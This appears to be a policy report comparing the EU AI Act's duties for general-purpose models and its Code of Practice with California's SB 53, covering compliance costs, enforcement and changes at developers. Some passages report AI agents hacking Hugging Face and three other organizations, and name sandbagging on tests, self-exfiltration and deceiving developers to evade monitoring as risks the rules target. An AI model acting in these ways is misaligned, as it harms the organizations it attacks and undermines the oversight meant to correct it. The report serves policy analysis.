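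In Europe, critics have complained mainly that regulators cannot check what companies tell them. In November 2026, three civil society organizations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) published an open letter to the EU's national leaders in the European Council. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, joined them. Uuk (2026) summarized the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules. The signatories argued that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also wanted the European Commission to follow up its recent requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal of models from the market.

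Computing power is a good example of the problem, because outsiders can only estimate how much was used to train a model. A regulator that accepts the developer's number without checking it lets the developer influence whether the strictest duties apply.

But the signatories asked for full enforcement of the AI Act and the Code of Practice, so they evidently think the rules are worth enforcing. The Commission has begun to build some of the capacity they want. According to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, the AI Office was adding 38 people as its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. It could interview companies' employees during investigations, and it had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing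 of enforcement. In Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind an earlier letter to the Commission, said that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

Audits may not solve the problem either. If an auditor only checks whether a company followed its own framework, the audit can confirm that the company ran every test it promised without showing whether those tests would catch a dangerous model. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could have this weakness.

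Kierans and colleagues found a precedent in the nuclear industry. They cited research describing how governance in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Operators completed the formal procedures while serious safety problems persisted. Kierans and colleagues concluded that AI developers should document how they deal with new risks as well as whether they followed a set procedure.

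Bommasani and colleagues drew a similar lesson from tobacco, writing that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent experts must check what companies claim. By the 1950s, strong evidence showed that smoking caused lung cancer, and the companies' own research confirmed the harm. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only one line on each pack, saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning, and they kept funding public statements that cast doubt on the science.

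These histories show that a company can satisfy a disclosure rule and remain dangerous. They don't show that AI developers are doing so, and Bommasani and colleagues said they were not attributing the tobacco companies' motives to AI companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all published unwelcome findings about their own models, something the tobacco companies had tried to avoid doing.

The incidents of summer 2026 are more direct evidence. An AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organizations during testing. Both developers had safety frameworks and had signed the EU's Code of Practice, but their frameworks did not prevent these serious failures. It is harder to say that the laws achieved nothing, because nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without them,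 or how much the companies would have told the public.

### How each side answers the others

Supporters of the existing-practice view can answer that a published framework helps others check a company's safety practices. An employee who knows the company skipped a promised test can report it with legal protection, even if the state has no laboratory of its own. Reporters and rival developers can compare frameworks. Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 on 19 December 2025, before any other major developer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan described how the company assesses the risks of cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, and how it would respond to an incident.

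They can also say that a modest law may be the first step toward a stronger one. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it asked for rules requiring developers to describe their tests and safeguards in more detail, and asked that regulators be able to update the rules. Wiener predicted that the outside audits he had included in SB 1047 could return under California's next governor. Newsom has since recommended mandatory independent testing.

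The best reply from the weak-law side is that the laws stop a developer from quietly weakening its safety framework but let it do so openly, by publishing a weaker version, giving its reasons and following the new version. If its competitors do the same, every company's duties shrink while the law still applies in full. SB 53 also follows only part of the "trust but verify" advice. It includes publication, whistleblower protection and incident reports, but not the independent evaluation that Bommasani and colleagues considered necessary.

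Supporters of the existing-practice view argue, against the heavy-burden view, that the laws dropped most of what companies had objected to. Anthropic contrasted SB 53's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Meta's complaint about standards that did not exist is also weaker under SB 53, because the company sets its own standard. The companies' one good answer is that breaking a once-voluntary promise now carries a penalty, so a cautious lawyer may advise them to promise less.

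Advocates of stronger laws answer that even outside checks need not be ruinous. Touzet said regulators should concentrate on the few providers that develop the most capable models, and those companies can best afford the checks. Kierans and colleagues pointed to aviation, where developers must document their software throughout its life and regulators audit the records. They argued that these rules helped the industry innovate by making it clearer who would be liable for an accident.

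Kierans and colleagues also noted that ordinary negligence law already exposes developers to lawsuits, even if they are as careful as the rest of their industry. In a 1932 case, a tugboat had no working radio receiver and cargo was lost. Few tugboats carried one at the time, but the court still found that the owner had breached its duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. Some of the legal risk that companies blame on frontier laws would therefore exist without them.

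Kierans and colleagues went further and claimed that better documentation would lower developers' costs overall. That is less convincing, because companies should have published more voluntarily if it saved them money, and Bommasani and colleagues found that much was still missing from what they published. The saving may be real but distant, since good records help in court only after something has gone wrong.

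### Five questions of fact

Advocates of all three views appeal to facts that researchers can at least partly check. Spending alone cannot distinguish the existing-practice view from the weak-law view, because compliance costs would be small under both. Evidence that the laws changed developers' conduct could distinguish them, for example if a developer kept a test it had planned to drop or published a result it would otherwise have kept private. Such changes are hard to observe because companies rarely announce cuts they decided not to make.

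| Question | If the burden is heavy | If the laws write down existing practice | If the laws are too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much money do developers spend that they would not have spent otherwise? | Large sums, hardest for smaller companies to bear | Little, mostly on filings and legal review | Little, and almost none on independent checks |
| How much do developers change what they do? | A lot, including releasing fewer open models | Little at the leading companies, more at the others, and fewer cuts later | Hardly at all, apart from new documents |
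| How long do the laws delay new models? | Long enough to lose customers or keep models off a market | Hardly at all, because the reports are ready at launch | Hardly at all, even when a model needs more testing |
| How much legal risk do they add? | A lot, because the standards are vague | Some, mainly from breaking published commitments | Too little to change a company's decisions |
| How much work do they duplicate? | A lot, because each government sets its own rules | Some, limited by how similar the laws are | Little, because the same documents satisfy several governments |

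## What the European Union requires of general-purpose models

Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act contain the EU's main duties for developers of general-purpose models. Article 53 covers every company that offers such a model in the EU and deals mostly with documentation and copyright. Article 55 adds safety duties for models with systemic risk, the top category. Neither article specifies how much testing or protection is enough. The Code of Practice is far more detailed, so the safety cost that the EU rules added depends mostly on how far the Code went beyond what a company already did.

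### Documentation, copyright and training data

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, each provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how the company trained and tested it, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request
- give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limits
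- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect when rightsholders have reserved their rights
- publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template

Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A company that releases a model under a free and open-source license, with public weights, is exempt from this requirement and from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

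Two of the Code's three chapters, summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), deal with these duties. Under the Transparency chapter, a signatory fills in a standard form on the model's licensing, architecture, training data, computing power and energy use. It keeps the form for ten years and has 14 days to answer companies that build on the model. Under the Copyright chapter, a signatory's web crawlers must not get around paywalls and must obey robots.txt files, which site owners use to keep crawlers out. The signatory must also try to stop the model from reproducing protected works and must give rightsholders a way to complain.

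The copyright policy and the training summary cost money and may leave a developer with less data. They protect authors and publishers rather than preventing catastrophe, so a study that counts everything the AI Act costs a company will overstate the cost of the Act's safety requirements.

Technical documentation is harder to classify because it includes both energy figures, which have little to do with catastrophic risk, and test results that a safety regulator needs. Developers of the most advanced models have to report those results under the Code's safety chapter anyway, so it makes sense to count them once, as a safety cost, and treat the rest of the documentation as ordinary paperwork.

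### The safety duties in Article 55

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* includes the Act's definition of systemic risk, which is a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through products built on them. A provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and adequately protect the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties still apply if the provider publishes the model's weights.

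According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold of 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the duties apply until the Commission agrees. It generally cannot cite its safeguards as a reason for exemption, because the Commission judges the model's risk without them. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change is significant, which the Commission normally takes to mean that it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

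### Who drafted the Code, and for how many companies

European standards bodies normally fill in the technical detail of EU product laws, but that can take years. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), a policy brief for the think tank interface, describes how the AI Office instead put 13 independent experts in charge of the text. More than 1,000 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments commented over four rounds of drafting. The Commission published the result on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began.

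The experts who led the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, according to their statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models and urged the Commission to update it or give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the classification.

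Soder and Prović estimated that about 33 models, from a smaller number of providers, were already above the threshold. The later Epoch AI count that CSIS used was much lower, so the public estimates are rough. If the threshold stays where it is while training runs grow, smaller companies will have to meet requirements that the drafters wrote with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in mind.

The chapter lets small and medium-sized companies put less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. It also lets any signatory skip some of the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on capability tests, apart from minor differences, and must pose no materially different danger.

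That exemption helps established developers most. The company must know the reference model well, including its architecture and safeguards, and the chapter assumes this knowledge only for the company's own models and for those whose weights and other relevant information it can obtain. A newcomer will rarely know enough about a competitor's closed model to use it as a reference, while an established developer can use its own models, including ones it released before the Code existed that never went through the Code's full assessment.

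### From the framework to the decision to release

A signatory must first write a safety and security framework, finishing it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before launch. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework sets out when the company will test the model during development, how it will judge the results, which safeguards it will add as risks grow, who is responsible, and when it expects to build a model that reaches the next level of risk. At least once a year, the company must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it.

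Before launch, the company carries out a full risk assessment, which always covers these dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health, fundamental rights or elections, and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm. It then gathers outside information, such as incident records and expert opinion, runs tests, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a grade such as "moderate".

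The tests have to bring out everything the model can do. Testers must be at least as good at this as the people who might misuse the model, and they must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They need enough computing power and, where appropriate, a version of the model without its usual refusals. The chapter gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests, so a company that leaves testing until the end could delay its launch.

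The company must then decide whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the listed dangers, its framework must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company adds a safety margin because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. It may continue developing or release the model only if it judges each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, limit access or withdraw the model, then repeat the assessment.

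Each company chooses its own risk tiers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) argued that setting the tiers in advance keeps a company from raising its tolerance for risk just before a launch. A company can still revise its framework, but it has to record and explain the change.

Unlike SB 53, the Code requires a signatory's framework, tests and risk estimates to be at least state of the art, which the chapter defines as going beyond the practices that providers already accept as best. A signatory that promises two easy tests and runs both has therefore not met its commitments. The requirement counters part of the weak-law view, but it adds a cost that is hard to predict, because the standard rises whenever researchers or competitors find better methods.

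### Safeguards and security

The chapter lets the company choose its safeguards. Its examples include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access only to vetted users at first. Given how the company plans to release the model, the safeguards must withstand attempts to get around them, including fine-tuning that removes the refusals.

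That last condition is hardest to meet for a company that publishes its weights, because anyone can then modify the model. Meta had raised the same problem about SB 1047, and the Code does not solve it. If the possibility of modification would make a model's risks unacceptable, a signatory has to keep the weights private or make the model less dangerous before publishing them.

Each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it will defend against. The goal must cover insiders and well-resourced criminals. The chapter describes these criminals as about ten experienced professionals who work for several months with up to €1 million and their own cyberattack tools, but no inside access. The goal does not have to cover hostile governments.

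The chapter then requires companies to keep a register of every copy of the weights, encrypt them, check the backgrounds of employees who can access them, and isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves out. A company may replace any of these protections with something that achieves the same purpose. The security duty does not apply to a model less capable than one that anybody can download, and it ends for any model once its developer publishes the weights. An open release therefore saves money on security, but it makes the safeguards harder to justify.

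### Reports and outside evaluators

By the day a model goes on sale, its developer must give the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The report describes how the company trained and tested the model, how it decided to proceed, and what would make its reasoning out of date. It includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can interpret the scores themselves. It also covers how the company plans to develop the model over the following six months.

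The company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith and an interim version explains why the risks are acceptable. The company normally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models. It must finish a new assessment before launching any change that materially undermines its original reasoning.

Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticized this condition for limiting outside scrutiny. The European rules require less publication than SB 53 does.

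Independent evaluators must test the model before launch, in addition to the developer's own staff. They must have expertise in the particular risk and no financial or management ties to the developer. A developer can go without them if the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. If it found nobody qualified, it has to treat its own results as less certain.

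After launch, the company must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to one with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow certain rules, and it normally may not delay their findings for more than 30 business days. Both duties could take a lot of staff time, and a version without safeguards is itself a security risk. The chapter does not set the number of evaluators, so the cost will depend largely on how many the AI Office considers adequate.

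### Incidents and responsibility inside the company

The Act requires companies to report serious incidents promptly, and the chapter sets deadlines for doing so. The deadlines run from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. A company must report even if it only suspects, on reasonable grounds, that its model led to the harm.

| Harm linked to the model | First report due within |
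|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report analyzing the cause is due within 60 days after that. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in 2026 would probably fall under the five-day deadline. The company has to keep incident records for at least five years.

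The governance rules assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company. A board committee or an independent body should oversee the risk, the executives in charge of research and products manage it, and another executive who does not run those businesses monitors their work. The company also has to give these people enough money, staff and computing power. According to Soder and Prović, earlier drafts contained whistleblower provisions, but the final text refers only to the existing EU directive, which probably would not protect employees in the United States. Most of the largest developers' staff work there.

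### What developers already did in mid-2025

The table compares the main safety duties with practice at the leading companies when the Code came out.

| Duty | Practice in mid-2025 | What the Code added |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Usual among the leaders | Set contents, a yearly review and an unredacted copy for the AI Office |
| Risk assessment | Tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks, uneven across the industry | Manipulation and loss of control in every full assessment, and standards for the quality of tests |
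| Acceptance criteria | Capability thresholds at some companies, rarely with a defined level of acceptable risk | Measurable tiers for all four dangers, a safety margin and a duty not to proceed if the risk is too high |
| Security | Company standards, such as Anthropic's ASL-3 | A minimum set of attackers and a list of protections |
| Model report | Test results published at the company's discretion | A detailed report to the AI Office, with regular updates |
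| Outside evaluation | For some models, by voluntary arrangement | The default for each new top model, and free access after launch |
| Incident reports | No common deadlines | First report within 2 to 15 days |
| Governance | Internal safety roles at some companies | Separate management and monitoring of risk |

CSET concluded that the chapter went "far beyond current industry practices". It cited assessments that found that almost no companies had defined acceptable levels of risk. It also cited a report that found that fewer than half of the companies reviewed described substantive tests for dangers such as bioterrorism or cyberterrorism, and that even those tests did not seem very valid.

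Soder and Prović wrote that the framework requirement mirrored policies OpenAI and Anthropic already had, but added details such as risk thresholds set in advance. They also compared the Code with earlier international agreements. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 had promised to test models before release and to stop development if they could not guarantee safety. The G7's code of conduct called for risk assessments and public reports. In their view, the Code turned principles that governments and companies already shared into deadlines, templates and legal consequences.

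The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because CSET judged the whole industry, while Soder and Prović compared the Code's structure with the best existing policies. Companies that had a framework in mid-2025 had to make it more specific, while those without one had to create it. Neither study measured cost. The evidence about what companies did comes mostly from what they published, so it may understate what they were already doing internally.

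Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy illustrates how much a well-prepared signatory had to add. By mid-2025 it had formal thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for the automation of AI research. It had none for manipulation or cyberattacks, though Anthropic promised to study cyberattacks further. Anthropic could also change the policy without asking a regulator.

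To meet the Code, Anthropic had to define tiers for two more dangers, send a regulator more detail than it published, and prepare to report incidents within days. These additions built on work the company was already paying for, including most of the serious testing and weight protection that would otherwise have been the most expensive part of the Code.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

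METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the safety chapter. Mistral, a French developer, also signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the documentation and copyright duties. It objected mainly to the copyright rules. This suggests that the safety commitments were not what xAI found hardest to accept, though one company's choice is limited evidence.

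Signing the Code makes compliance easier to prove. CSET described the benefit as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a signatory that follows the Code complies with the Act. However, Articles 53 and 55 reserve that presumption for companies that follow official European standards. Until such standards exist, companies may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but a signatory still has to show that it followed it.

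Meta, which refused to sign the Code, must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. According to the European Commission, Meta has to explain why its own methods are adequate, and the Commission then assesses the explanation. Meta doesn't have to hand over five random samples from each test or follow the Code's timetable, but Article 55 still requires it to evaluate its models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure its systems.

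Whether Meta saves money by not signing the Code depends on how the Commission judges such explanations. Soder and Prović expected companies outside the Code to face closer scrutiny, and CSET thought the Code would indicate how much rigor regulators expect from everyone. If both are right, a company that refuses to sign will do much of the same work and spend more on lawyers to defend the differences. It could still save money on measures that the Code requires but the Act does not.

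### Older models and the 2026 amendments

Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats every version that a company builds from the same large pre-training run as one model. A company could therefore release a much-improved version under a new name in 2026 and still have until 2027, if the first version was on the market in time. Outsiders often cannot tell which releases qualify, since companies rarely say which pre-training run a model came from.

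The Commission was also lenient in the first year. It expected companies to notify it of new models promptly, but said it would treat providers that could not immediately meet all of the Code's commitments as acting in good faith and help them comply. Spending in 2025 and 2026 therefore understates the long-run cost, which will rise as the exception for older models ends and the AI Office uses its enforcement powers.

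In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the law postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027. High-risk systems, which include some used in employment and law enforcement, are a separate category from general-purpose models. The law also banned more uses of AI and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

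The Digital Omnibus left the main duties for general-purpose models "generally unchanged", according to the law firm CMS (2026). In the revised text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 55 still contains the same four duties, and the Code remains a way to meet them. However, the Commission itself now assesses whether a code of practice is adequate, after taking advice. A frontier developer that also sells high-risk systems gained more time to comply for those systems, but its safety duties for the underlying model did not get lighter.

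## What California's SB 53 requires, and what it changed

SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's state-of-the-art standard, so its cost depends on how much a company promises in its framework and how easily it can take a promise back.

The law deals with catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does one of three things:

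- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that people can find elsewhere in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and falls in share prices. It is narrower than the EU's list of dangers, which includes harmful manipulation. The EU's Code also covers a model's help to a human hacker who directs the attack, which California's definition seems to leave out.

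### The framework and the duty to follow it

Large frontier developers must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practices
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them
- applying safeguards based on the test results
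- reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- internal governance to make sure that staff carry out these processes
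- managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

The law sets no minimum for any of these. In September 2025, legislative staff wrote that the bill required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. On that reading, a company that uses no outside evaluators can say so and still comply.

The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer publishes a framework that does not comply with the law, or departs from its own framework. The Attorney General could probably bring a case over a framework that omits a required subject, but not over a weak test that the company described accurately.

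A developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security if published. It has to explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

### Reports on models, incidents and internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A company below the revenue threshold has to include only its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Most companies would put nearly all of this on a product page anyway.

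A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can include these in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model. For a company that already describes its risk tests there, the added cost is mostly that of a legal check that nothing is missing.

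Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
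- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behavior

Theft of a model's weights is therefore not reportable in itself, whereas the EU's Code requires a first report on it within five days.

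The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days. The objection is weak because the report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally, and the developer can amend it later.

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. The public cannot obtain these summaries or the incident reports through records requests. From 1 January 2027, the office will publish an annual report on incidents with the companies' names removed.

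### Employees, and who owes which duty

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer of any size may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, or use contracts to stop them from reporting it. They can report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with authority over the problem. If an employee shows that reporting probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees.

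Large developers must also have a channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern and quarterly updates to officers and directors.

The table lists the duties in the final law, as the California Legislature enacted it.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | No duty | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
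| Report on each new model | Basic facts | Basic facts, plus summaries of risk assessments and results |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same |
| Risk from internal use | No duty | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | Same, plus nothing materially false or misleading about following the framework |
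| Risk staff | No retaliation, and a clear notice of their rights | Same, plus an anonymous reporting channel |
| Civil penalty | None in the act | Up to $1 million per violation |

The act requires smaller frontier developers to publish transparency reports but sets no fine for those that don't. Their main legal risk under the act is a lawsuit by an employee.

One provision, meant to limit duplicate work, lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as California's. A developer can then meet the state duty by following the federal rule. The provision does not cover the rules of other states or the EU.

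### How the bill shrank in 2025

SB 53 began as a smaller bill. The Senate first passed it 37 to 0, when it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers. Amendments in the Assembly added the duties to publish frameworks and model reports, according to the Senate's later floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025). LegiScan lists the Senate's final vote in September as 29 to 8.

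The bill was at its strictest in July 2025. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 16 July hearing, sets out the changes that Wiener accepted that day. They included yearly outside audits, which would start in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Developers would also have had to tell the state when a model first crossed a danger threshold they had set. The committee added a $100 million revenue test to spare startups.

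Most of the stricter provisions were gone by early September. The second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 11 September, says the amendments were meant to address opponents' concerns. The table compares the July text with the final law.

| | July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million, including affiliates |
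| Level of detail | Testing procedures, thresholds and safeguards "in specific detail" | How the company approaches ten subjects |
| Outside audits | Yearly, from 2030 | None |
| Risk from internal use | Published assessments | Confidential summaries |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Crossing a danger threshold | Report to the state the first time | No report |
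| Decision to release a model | Published reasoning and limits of the tests | No equivalent duty |
| Cyberattacks | Models that conduct or assist in them | Models that carry them out without meaningful human oversight |
| Protected whistleblowers | All employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Employees who handle critical risks |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 to $10 million, depending on the violation | $1 million |
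| Source | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | California Legislature |

Dropping the audit requirement probably saved developers the most money. An auditor would have needed staff who understood both corporate compliance and AI model safety, and access to internal records every year. The loss of the report on crossed thresholds may matter more to the public. Companies would have had to tell the state when they concluded that a model was becoming dangerous, before anyone was hurt.

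Some of the September changes added duties. The framework now had to cover internal governance and recognized standards, and companies had to review it every year. Lawmakers also created the lighter set of duties for smaller developers. Under the July version, a company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have had the full duties if its revenue was $200 million and none if it was $50 million. The final law gives it the lighter duties in both cases.

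The final law is less lenient than the drop in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million suggests. In the July version of the bill, the $10 million maximum applied only to a company's repeat knowing violations that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The maximum for the first such violation was $1 million, as it is now.

The July text set much lower limits for less serious violations. A company that unknowingly broke the rules without endangering anyone faced a fine of at most $10,000, and it could avoid the fine for a first violation by correcting the mistake within 30 days. The final law has a single maximum of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity, and no correction period. A large developer that mistakenly publishes a report a week late therefore faces a higher maximum fine under the final law than under the July text, though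 a court would presumably fine it far less than the maximum.

The Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to a possible $1 million fine for a "paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They had a good case, since the July version of the bill had lower penalties and a grace period, which lawmakers removed along with the audits. The groups also wanted the law to state that a developer has no duties for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. Lawmakers did not add this, but the omission matters less than it did in SB 1047, because SB 53 does not make developers liable for harm caused by a modified model.

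Their main objection was that a revenue test leaves out small companies with dangerous models, and they cited DeepSeek as an example. Newsom's own working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size. A wider law would have cost the industry more in total, but it would have removed the advantage that smaller competitors now have over companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

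### What changed at the developers

The leading companies had safety frameworks before Newsom signed the law. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework the same year. Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, and Meta and xAI introduced theirs in 2025. Anthropic later claimed some credit, writing that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own.

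Even without SB 53, these five companies would therefore have had most of the cost of having a framework. The law made the frameworks legally binding, listed the subjects they must cover, and required reports to the state. The effect of those reports is the hardest to assess from outside because they are confidential. A company might have started to assess the risks of its internal models more carefully because it has to send California a summary, and nobody outside the company and the state would know.

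No agency has to approve or grade the frameworks. The July version of the bill would have come closer to a regular check, because auditors would have reported any passage too unclear for them to tell whether the company had complied.

Anthropic, which was well prepared, calls its December 2025 compliance plan the Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Anthropic, the plan covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and sabotage by AI systems, and sets out tiers for judging how capable a model is in each area.

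The company wrote that much of the framework reflected "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". The framework did add tiers for cyberattacks, but the EU's Code had already required them. The company says the new framework serves SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", so only part of the cost of writing it is due to the California law.

SB 53 is more clearly the reason the framework is public, because the EU's Code requires developers to publish at most a summary. This was a small change for Anthropic, which had published its scaling policy since 2023.

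### Anthropic's scaling policy after the law took effect

Two months after publishing the compliance framework, Anthropic rewrote its best-known set of safety commitments.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Its main parts are recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of the company's own safety goals, and regular risk reports with provisions for outside review. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

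Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a separate compliance framework, not its scaling policy, although the February scaling policy looks like the kind of retreat that the law's supporters wanted to prevent. In December the company wrote that the framework would fill this role and that the scaling policy would remain voluntary. Anthropic repeats the distinction on its page about voluntary commitments, and the February policy is described as voluntary in its first sentence.

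If that division holds, the pledge to pause was never enforceable under SB 53, and removing it did not trigger the duty to publish a justification within 30 days. An aggressive Attorney General might dispute this, because the law defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the scaling policy fits that description. But the law also requires the developer to write and publish the framework, and Anthropic has clearly stated which document is its framework.

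SB 53 still affects the voluntary policy in one way, by barring frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk. If Anthropic claimed in its scaling policy to follow a safeguard it had secretly dropped, it could face a penalty, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. It may still announce that it will no longer follow the safeguard.

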